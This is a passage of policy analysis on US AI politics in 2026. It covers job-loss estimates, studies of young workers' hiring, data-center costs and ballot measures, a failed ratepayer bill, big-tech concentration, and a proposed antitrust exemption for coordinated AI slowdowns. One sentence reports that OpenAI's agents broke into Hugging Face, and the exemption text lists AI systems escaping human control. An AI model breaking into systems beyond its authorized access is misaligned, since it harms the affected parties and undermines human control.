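The best-known number in this debate comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate labor committee. The staff estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years, including 89 percent of fast food and counter jobs, 64 percent of accounting jobs and 47 percent of jobs driving heavy trucks.

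The staff produced the figure as follows:

1. They took a federal database that lists 15,638 tasks across 774 occupations, such as the separate duties of a nurse or a cashier.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate each task by whether AI and machines could automate it within ten years: not at all, with a human involved, partly or fully.
3. They combined the ratings into one score per occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones.
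4. They converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced.
5. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results.

For truck drivers, 47 percent of about 2.2 million people gives the report's figure of 1,031,940 jobs.

Step 4, which turns scores into displaced employees, matters most and has the least support. The report does not explain how it made this conversion, yet its method implies the loss of 1.3 million registered nurses. Software that can do some of a worker's tasks does not necessarily eliminate the job. If AI takes over nurses' record-keeping, a hospital may employ fewer nurses, or its nurses may spend more time with patients. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that cheaper services or new industries might create.

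The staff acknowledged "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and wrote that no one knows what will happen. They called the result one potential future, in which corporations push aggressively to replace workers. The 97 million figure is a rough measure of how much work a 2025 language model classified as automatable, so politicians who quote it as a forecast of unemployment are claiming more than the staff did.

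The report's quotations from companies are better evidence of what employers intend than the layoff totals it sets beside them. JPMorgan Chase told investors that it expected about 10 percent fewer operations staff over five years while business grew by more than 25 percent. UPS reported delivering the same volume in a quarter with three million fewer work hours. Walmart's 70,000 job cuts, one of the layoff totals, were spread over five years, so some predate ChatGPT.

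### From a robot tax to driverless trucks

Sanders's staff proposed a long list of remedies, most of which go much further than counting layoffs. One overlaps with Hawley and Warner's reporting bill because it would make companies say when layoffs are due to automation. The table compares the main remedies with that bill and with a California bill on driverless trucks.

| Proposal | What it would require | Party doctrine it strains |
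|---|---|---|
| Layoff reporting (Hawley and Warner) | Quarterly reports on AI's effects on jobs | Republican promise to slash regulation |
| Robot tax (Sanders's staff) | A tax on AI and automation technology, with the proceeds going to affected workers | Republican tax breaks for investment, and Democratic hopes for AI's benefits |
| 32-hour week (Sanders's staff) | A shorter standard week with no loss of pay | Republican opposition to labor mandates; also goes beyond the Democratic platform |
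| Worker ownership (Sanders's staff) | Large firms give workers at least 20 percent of their stock and 45 percent of board seats | Both parties' acceptance of shareholder control |
| Human operators in heavy trucks (California) | A trained person aboard a driverless truck | Republican deregulation, and some Democrats' support for technology firms |

The robot tax best shows why the populist alliance is narrow. Sanders's staff argue that the tax code favors machines over people, because companies can write off equipment quickly but pay taxes on wages. They blame Trump's 2025 tax law for expanding those write-offs by more than $360 billion over ten years. A Republican who voted for that law would have to back undoing part of it to support Sanders. Hawley can share Sanders's complaint about executives without accepting any remedy that involves higher taxes or more unions.

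Trucking divides Democrats as well. In presentations quoted in the staff report, Aurora told investors that its driverless trucks could cut customers' driver costs by roughly 24 to 40 percent, and listed "no workers compensation" among the advantages. The report's policy list includes overtime pay for truckers but not a requirement to keep a driver in the cab. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill with votes from both parties that would have required a human operator in heavy driverless trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on the ground that state regulators already had enough authority. The veto set him against unions, which supported the bill and are among his party's closest allies.

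Some unions have negotiated protections that legislators have not enacted. The staff report cites dockworkers on both coasts, whose contracts protect them from being replaced by automation, and video game testers at a Microsoft subsidiary, whose agreement commits the company to using AI in ways that do not harm workers. Such contracts cover only union members, who made up 9 percent of American workers in 2024.

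### What the employment studies measured

The most detailed American evidence uses payroll records from ADP, a company that processes pay for millions of workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford sorted occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI and followed employment in each group through June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

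The 19 percent shortfall is relative to young workers in the less exposed occupations, and does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose about 10 percent in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a 19 percent shortfall, so close to half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

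Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the change came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little increase in departures. It was concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that depend on skills learned through practice.

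When the paper's first version appeared in 2025, Google economists blamed interest rates for the gap, according to Fortune (2026). High rates make companies hire less, and technology firms, which are heavily exposed to AI, may be especially sensitive to them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered that the gap kept widening well after rates peaked and remained when they controlled for rates and remote work or left out technology firms. They also listed evidence against their own interpretation. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before most people used generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They describe their results as patterns and do not claim to have proved that AI caused them.

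French data point in a similar direction. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published in October 2026, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Terminations were also falling, and firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

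Canada is the main counterexample. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), from Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). That suggests a broader cause, such as a weak economy, though AI could still have made the fall somewhat steeper in exposed jobs.

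The Bank of Canada's findings partly match the American and French results. Since 2019, unemployed Canadians have found it harder to get work in occupations highly exposed to AI, but workers in those occupations have not lost or left jobs noticeably more often than others. That period includes the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of the trend.

### One set of results, two arguments

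Brynjolfsson and colleagues report both the 19 percent gap and no widespread displacement, so senators can accurately cite their work for or against acting now. The senators disagree about how much proof Congress needs before it acts. Hawley and Sanders think that if Congress waits for national unemployment to rise, it will act after the damage is done. Members who worry about slowing a useful technology can reply that employers' caution about interest rates, tariffs or a recession could produce similar numbers.

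The studies do not support either side's strongest claims. They show nothing like the loss of 97 million jobs or unemployment of 10 to 20 percent, but they cannot rule those outcomes out, because data that end in June 2026 reflect the effects of models that are already out of date. It is also hard to argue that AI has had no effect on work, since researchers in the United States and France find similar declines in the hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI.

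The evidence best supports modest measures, and it suggests that the Hawley-Warner bill should shift its emphasis from layoffs toward hiring. If the harm comes from jobs that employers never advertise, a count of layoffs will miss most of it. The bill's requirement to report unfilled positions may catch some cases, but a company that has stopped planning to hire graduates has no unfilled position to report. The senators' proposed survey questions about hires and job postings would measure this harm better.

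The people losing out so far also make a weak political base. A 23-year-old who never received a job offer has no former employer to protest against and usually no union. Many of the jobs that Sanders's staff and the unions emphasize, in warehouses, trucking and restaurants, depend more on physical work than the jobs where the Stanford team found losses, which rely on written knowledge. Populists may therefore be campaigning hardest for the workers AI has affected least so far, although better robots could change that.

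### Who pays for a data center

The costs of a data center are easier to see, and to blame on someone, than job losses from AI. A utility that connects one may have to build power lines, substations or generating plants, and state regulators decide how it recovers the cost. If the utility spreads the cost over all its customers, households help pay for equipment they did not need.

If the upgrades cost $300 million and the utility recovers the money equally from one million customers over ten years, each pays $2.50 a month before interest. Politico's poll on local data centers showed that even increases of a few dollars matter politically. A data center can also lower its neighbors' bills if it pays more than it costs to serve, because the extra money covers part of the existing grid. The political fight is mostly about who pays for the new equipment.

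The Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate* (2026) reported that majorities of Americans are extremely or very concerned about how data centers affect electricity prices or nearby water supplies. It also reported that about six in ten Americans, including most Republicans, would limit the number of new data centers. Fewer than half of Republicans had favored limits in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, so Republican opinion is less settled than either poll alone suggests.

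On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side favoring data centers lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, cited electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also cited pollution and noted that Black environmental organizers had been fighting these projects for years.

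The 40-to-1 record overstates national opposition, because people usually organize ballot measures where they already have support. The totals also do not show how each party's voters split, so they cannot be used to calculate an index of likeness. They do suggest that Republicans did not oppose the measures as a bloc, unless nearly all of the 41 places leaned heavily Democratic.

In Texas, Democratic candidates turned the same anger into an argument against the state's Republican government. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had urged her opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet. An organizer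 in El Paso told Ruddock that rural counties had noticed the state giving billions to data centers while closing schools for lack of money. The results show that these positions did not prevent either candidate from winning, but not that they decided the races, since Democrats did well nationally that year.

### Why a 417–3 bill failed in the Senate

On September 16, 2026, the House voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill led by Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. Two weeks later the Senate voted 57–43 to take it up, three short of the 60 votes needed for cloture. The Senate split almost entirely along party lines, although the bill's requirements had not changed.

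The voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in the Senate would have required state utility commissions only to consider making large power users pay for the grid upgrades they cause. The commissions would have had one year to start and two to finish, and could then have decided to do nothing, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). The bill would also have written into law parts of a voluntary pledge that Trump had arranged with more than 300 utilities, technology companies and others.

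Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, first tried to pass it by unanimous consent on September 17. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected and offered his own bill, which would have required large users to finance the upgrades. He also wanted developers to consult communities, conserve water and use clean energy. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected to Heinrich's bill, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

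Only four Democrats voted to proceed on September 30: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia. All 53 Republicans voted yes. Counting the independents who sit with them, Democrats voted 4–43. The Rice index was 83 for Democrats and 100 for Republicans, and the likeness between the parties was 9. In the House, where three members voted no, likeness was at least 98 whichever party they belonged to.

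Senators from both parties said that data centers should pay their own way. Husted argued that this would keep construction going. Without action, he said, "communities will reject plans, construction will slow and China will gain ground." The November ballot results confirmed his prediction that communities would reject plans. Democrats wanted a federal requirement, and Senator Chuck Schumer, their leader, said of the Republicans, "They want it optional, which means zero." The parties agreed on who should pay but split, as they usually do over regulation, on whether the law should require it. Trump had signed his voluntary AI safety accord the day before the vote.

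The election made compromise less likely. Husted was defending his seat against Sherrod Brown, a former Democratic senator whose ads called Husted the "face of data centers", and the race could help decide control of the Senate. *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Punchbowl News report that Democrats had to choose between blocking a popular proposal and giving Husted a win on the defining issue of his race. Democrats denied that politics had anything to do with their decision to block the bill.

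Electoral advantage cannot be the whole explanation, because Evans was also in a toss-up race and nearly every House Democrat voted for the bill he led. House Democrats had less to bargain with than Senate Democrats, who had enough votes to hold out for a stronger bill. Republicans could probably have passed the bill in the House without Democratic votes, so voting against it would have looked bad and achieved nothing. The House vote is an example of the pseudo-consensus found in state legislatures.

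The Democrats were right that the bill was weak. Husted called it the only available path to lower electricity prices, but a state could have taken two years to consider a rule and then rejected it. Still, the bill would have required state commissions to hold proceedings and hear the case for protecting households, and some states might have adopted strong rules as a result. Congress could still have required more later, though passing the bill could have reduced the pressure to do so.

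Local anger also did not predict which Democrats would cross over. Georgia has large data centers, and Ossoff was up for reelection there. But Virginia has many as well, some next to homes, and Warner, who had joined Hawley to count lost jobs, voted no.

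## Concentration of power in large technology firms

Sanders and Hawley blame the same few companies for the dangers of AI and for the jobs it may take. Politicians in both parties distrusted these companies before they had much to say about AI. Some now want AI rules because they think the firms are too powerful to go unsupervised. Others, often just as hostile to the firms, oppose them because they think rules would protect the firms from competitors.

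### Two kinds of distrust

Democratic concern about concentrated power comes from antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade and conduct that monopolizes a market. From the late 1970s, courts and agencies judged business practices mainly by whether they raised prices for consumers. Lina Khan, then a law student, argued in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) that this test missed the power of a company like Amazon, which could keep prices low for years while owning the marketplace and warehouses its rivals needed. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, ran for president in 2020 on a plan to stop the largest platforms from both running a marketplace and selling on it. Biden made Khan chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2021, and the agency sued Amazon two years later.

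Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sponsored a bill that would have stopped dominant platforms from favoring their own products. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16–6 in January 2022, but it never got a floor vote.

Republican distrust grew out of complaints about speech. In the late 2010s, conservatives accused Facebook, Twitter and Google of removing or hiding their posts. A 2019 bill by Hawley would have ended large platforms' immunity from lawsuits over what users post, unless the FTC certified that they moderated without political bias. The complaints spread through the party after Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump in January 2021. Some Republicans then came to hold views close to Khan's. Steve Bannon had already wanted to regulate Facebook and Google like utilities, and JD Vance, then an Ohio senator, said in 2024 that Khan was one of the few Biden officials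 doing a good job.

The two groups agree most about competition, since both think a few firms have too much of the market, but they object for different reasons. Warren and Khan ask whether a company squeezes suppliers, buys up rivals or overcharges. Hawley and Bannon care at least as much about which opinions it suppresses, what it shows to children and whether it is loyal to the United States.

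The two sides want opposite things on speech, because many Democrats thought the platforms removed too few false posts. They agree more easily on protecting children. Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act of 2025 would ban AI companion chatbots for minors. But antitrust does little to protect children, because a harmful chatbot is no safer when a small company makes it.

Some Republicans attack large technology firms at home but defend them abroad out of national loyalty. Vance, by then vice president, told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments increasing pressure on its technology companies. Warren sees the same policy as a way for firms to escape oversight. In July 2026 she accused AI firms of turning contested regulatory questions into trade concessions that avoid public scrutiny (Stanciuc, 2026, *Warren accuses AI firms of using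 trade deals to escape oversight*).

Hawley does not speak for his party on this subject. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, said his "populist push" against AI exposed a split with Trump, who takes a hands-off approach to the industry and its billionaires.

### How size becomes power in AI

Training a frontier model takes specialized chips, data centers, money, and data. A few companies are strong in several of these.

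The AI supply chain is most concentrated in chips. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for a single quarter in November 2026, about 93 percent of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). This shows how much of the world's spending on AI passes through one supplier, though it is not a measure of market share. When chips are scarce, the supplier's choice of customers affects who can compete.

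Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also invest in the developers. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, and found that the developers had to spend much of the invested money on their investor's cloud services. If a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer that must spend $3 billion of it on the investor's servers, the investor gets most of its cash back as revenue, keeps its stake, and has a customer that would find it expensive to leave. The staff also worried that such deals could give the investor sensitive information about a company it competes with.

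Without the deals, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have become serious rivals to Google. But the deals also made it more expensive to enter the market. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Few start-ups could persuade investors to back even a fraction of that.

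Large firms have two advantages in data. A company with a search engine, email service or social network already holds enormous amounts of text and has users to whom it can offer a new model. If courts or Congress make developers pay for training material, large firms will find it easiest to pay.

### Bills aimed at the companies

Members of both parties have sponsored bills to limit these advantages, though few directly concern antitrust. In December 2024, Warren and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that would make the Defense Department seek competition for its cloud and AI contracts and avoid dependence on one supplier. It would affect only military purchases, but the department buys enough to help smaller suppliers survive.

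Hawley has concentrated on letting people sue AI companies. With Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, he proposed treating AI systems as products, so that people harmed by a defective one could sue its developer. With Blumenthal he proposed letting people sue companies that train models on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent. He defends such ideas by appealing to property and individual rights. "Is it not the right of an individual artist to protect their art," he asked while arguing against blocking state AI laws, NOTUS reported. A Democrat can vote the same way out of concern for artists' bargaining power with corporations.

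A proposal on chip access has come closest to enactment. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the GAIN AI Act, and Warren backed it. According to *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025), from Banks's office, the bill would have given American buyers a right of first refusal when a chipmaker applied for a license to export advanced chips to China. The chipmaker could not have sent scarce chips to a Chinese customer while an American customer was waiting for them.

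The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group for the large chipmakers, urged leaders of both chambers to remove the language, as Punchbowl News' *Chip industry fights 'America First' export control proposal* reported. The Senate passed it in its fiscal 2026 defense bill, but the agreement with the House left it out, according to MeriTalk. The office of its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the administration nonetheless adopted the act's core principles in a January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 chip. In July 2026 Banks and Warren were again working to put chip measures into the defense bill, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, this time with support from members of both parties.

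The GAIN AI Act combines the two traditions. Banks could present it as putting America first, and Warren could present it as a way to get chips to start-ups and universities. But the largest American buyers of chips are the cloud companies, and the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported the measure. Its right of first refusal for American buyers would limit Nvidia's choice of customers but do little for a small buyer who cannot match a large buyer's order.

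### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Critics of AI regulation mostly fear the form illustrated by Yandle's bootleggers, in which large firms support rules that burden small firms more.

If licensing, audits and incident reporting cost every developer $5 million a year, they would consume half the revenue of a company with $10 million in sales but only 0.01 percent of the revenue of a company with $50 billion. A licensing requirement hurts a new company more than a reporting duty does, because the company earns nothing while it waits for approval. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, warned that a regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", according to Fortune (2026). He called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue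 driver's licenses.

Conservatives had made this argument before the September alarm. Vance said in his Paris speech that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. A week after the staff warnings began, *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (Bolt, 2026) applied the argument to the talks in Congress.

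Suspicion of AI executives who call for regulation usually falls on Dario Amodei of Anthropic, because he asks for the most. He told ABC News in June that government should be able, within narrow limits, to block the deployment of unsafe technology (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*). His *Policy on the AI Exponential* also complained that political institutions move far too slowly for a technology advancing this fast. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* replied that his calls for regulation deserve skepticism because he has so much money at stake in the AI race.

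Skepticism is fair, but a company's interest in a rule does not make the rule bad. A better test is whom the rule would cover. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks legislators to reduce the hurdles for smaller companies that do not work at the frontier. Several laws and bills already do so, including New York's RAISE Act and the Lieu-Moran kill switch bill, which apply only to companies with revenue of around $500 million or more. At that size, the $5 million in the example above is 1 percent of revenue, which is a burden but hardly a barrier. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, S.2938, is more open to the objection because its threshold is based on computing power, not revenue, so it could cover a young company with rich backers and no sales. Such a company could probably afford to comply, though, since it can pay for that much computing.

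A threshold has drawbacks. It gives firms just below it a reason to stay there, and lawmakers can lower it later. It also protects only companies that build models. If the rules delay a frontier model or make it more expensive, the thousands of small businesses that build products on it will bear some of the delay or expense.

Representative Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, raises a different objection, which a threshold does not answer. After Amodei said he would help advocate for AI guardrails in the coming months, Massie wrote that technology executives draft the laws that regulate them and set up political action committees to fund the politicians who pass those laws. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Most people who warn of regulatory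 capture expect rules heavy enough to keep small firms out, but Massie's complaint applies equally to rules too weak to constrain large ones.

The Illinois frontier law gives Massie's argument some support, since Anthropic helped shape it and then backed it, but the law's audits are a real new burden on the companies. His remedy is a president and cabinet secretaries who would break the cycle. The closest thing to a test of that remedy so far is the accord Trump made directly with the companies in September, which nobody can enforce.

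### Small firms get a caucus

Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, founded the Innovators Caucus in September 2026 to represent small AI businesses. Its goals include giving those businesses a role in making AI policy and starting work on a federal framework for regulating AI, according to Solender.

The caucus accepts that Congress will write rules and wants small companies involved in writing them. This version of the capture argument is more practical than Massie's and doesn't require denying that AI is dangerous. In August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Subramanyam asked that the FRONTIER Act, the comprehensive bill by Obernolte and Trahan, include language on containing AI systems, and pressed for a September markup (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

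Small firms have different interests, though. A company that sells a cheap model wants to avoid expensive regulatory requirements on it. One that rents a frontier model to run a legal or medical service may want its supplier tested, because a failure in the model would ruin its own business too. Both would like early notice of new models, but neither would take part in a meeting where the largest laboratories agreed on when to release them.

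Another cross-party group, the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, focuses on the risks of advanced systems. Its founders are the Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, who wrote the kill switch bill with Lieu. Whitesides told Newsweek that the choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether was a false one.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

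Laboratories that are afraid to slow down alone could agree to slow down together, but that may break the law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of justification, and judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement among rivals to delay releasing better products closely resembles an agreement to limit output, which courts usually condemn.

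Safety is a weak defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. AI laboratories might persuade a court that their case is different if they agreed to limit only releases that tests had shown to be dangerous. An agreement to slow the whole field would be much closer to the engineers' ban.

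The Sherman Act restricts agreements between companies, so any company may slow down by itself. Speaker Johnson's advice that the companies should slow down if they want to is therefore legally sound for a company acting alone, but companies that agreed to slow down together would risk violating the Act. Trump's accord does not change this, because a president cannot suspend the Act by signing a document with executives.

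Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, raised the problem in June, after Anthropic had published an essay on the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. In the second week of September the question stopped being theoretical:

1. Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development. He wrote that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations and that it would help if government mediated.
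2. Two days later Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation.
3. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would leave paying subscribers with worse ones, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. They argue that the companies made the agreement openly and that it was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to Stan's *The AI slowdown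 pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They cite no leaked documents and do not allege that the safety fears are fake.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Executives can all say that AI is moving too fast without promising each other anything, and companies can work together on safety for weeks without promising to delay a product. Even if the suit fails, a cautious lawyer would now tell an executive not to ask in public whether cooperation is allowed, because the plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

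### The exemption in the defense bill

Two senators had started on an exemption before Amodei asked for one. On July 13 Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Banks filed an amendment to the annual defense bill. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would protect companies that cooperate against a list of AI risks, including help with building weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, theft by China, systems that escape human control, and self-improvement that could lead to any of the others. It would work like this:

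1. Companies could share information or assistance about a listed risk without telling the government first.
2. Companies could also coordinate a delay or a limit on developing, training or releasing AI. Before doing so they would have to notify the attorney general in writing, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction.
3. Anyone receiving shared information would need internal controls to stop it being used for other purposes.
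4. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that security was their exclusive purpose.

Suppose two laboratories find that their newest models can improve themselves and agree to stop training for 90 days. They notify the attorney general and stop, and a customer sues. The exemption probably protects the laboratories if their emails discuss only the danger, but it may not if one executive wrote that the pause would be a good time to raise prices.

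The burden of proof makes the exemption narrower than its critics suggest, but its safeguards have gaps. The companies need only notify the attorney general, and the text does not require them to wait for approval. The notice would be confidential, so customers and small rivals might not learn why a product was late. The ban on using the exemption for price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts covers information-sharing but does not mention coordinated delays. The drafters may have feared that a ban on boycotts would outlaw the delays they wanted to allow. The exclusive-purpose requirement would still exclude most abuses.

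Banks and Schiff introduced a stand-alone version on July 23, with support in the House from Whitesides and Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), a release from Banks's office, presents it mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage, especially "distillation", in which a rival copies a model's abilities by querying it millions of times. The release does not mention agreed delays. It quotes 16 supporters, an unusual mix that includes Google, the Heritage Foundation, the America First Policy Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but no progressive antimonopoly group. Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in 2025 and is now at the conservative group American Compass, called the exemption "well crafted".

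*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 17 that senators had secured the exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year. In July, the measure could be seen as a way to stop Chinese theft. By the time the wider public heard of it, Amodei's essay had come out, and the measure looked like permission for the largest AI companies to slow down together.

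Republicans who disagree about AI regulation attacked the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies on the same day. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican FTC chairman, said that companies asking for regulation were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that adding an antitrust exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration also described the companies' request as "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

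At a Senate hearing that day, Cruz said of executives who warn they are about to destroy the world, "how about, don't." Hawley, who wants mandatory testing, said there was "no world" in which he would let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together", according to a Politico item reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026).

Writers on the left were as hostile, for partly different reasons. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that the real motive for a slowdown might be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending money, and told Democrats to use existing laws. That motive is plausible, since a truce would let every company spend less on the race. But a truce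 would not cancel contracts the companies have already signed, and Anthropic's alone run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

The exemption may fit the definition of a cross-cutting issue better than any of the safety bills. It divides Banks from Hawley, populist Republicans who both distrust China and large technology firms. Among Democrats, it divides Schiff and Whitesides from the antimonopoly writers, although fewer elected Democrats have taken a public position against it. There has been no roll call to confirm the split.

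The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed antitrust experts from across the political spectrum, and almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common answer was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation but that guidance would help. Companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another feared that a statute would soon be out of date.

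Guidance is quicker to correct than a statute, but a business review letter gives only the Justice Department's position. It would not have stopped the four consumers in *Buist* from suing, and the department cannot promise that the next administration will take the same position.

One of the Chamber's experts thought the best policy was regulation in advance, because the major developers had shown that their own incentives would not keep AI safe. Regulation would also avoid most of the antitrust problem. If Congress made every frontier developer hold a new model for 21 days of government testing, as Warner's S.5061 in effect proposes, no company would need a rival's agreement to wait. Hawley can consistently refuse an antitrust exemption because he wants the government to impose the duty. A member who rejects both the exemption and compulsory rules is relying on each laboratory to slow down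 alone, which the laboratories say they cannot risk doing.

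## The dispute over overriding state AI laws

Members of both parties have cooperated more effectively on state AI laws than on the antitrust exemption or mandatory testing, but mostly to block proposals. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a clause that would have suspended state AI laws for ten years. Since then the White House and members of both parties have tried other ways to override state laws, but none has passed Congress.

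### A ten-year suspension inside a budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans added to their budget bill a ten-year ban on states enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The ban would have exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology. Congress had no federal AI rules to replace the state ones. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the text on May 14, as Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reported.

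Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one through reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate and so avoids the need for 60 votes to end it. With 53 senators, they did not need any Democratic votes.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave the main argument for the ban. He said Congress is responsible for interstate commerce and that a "hodgepodge" of state rules would be a bad outcome, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the House language "probably too broad" but also thought Congress must set national standards for AI. They disagreed about whether Congress should block state laws before writing its own.

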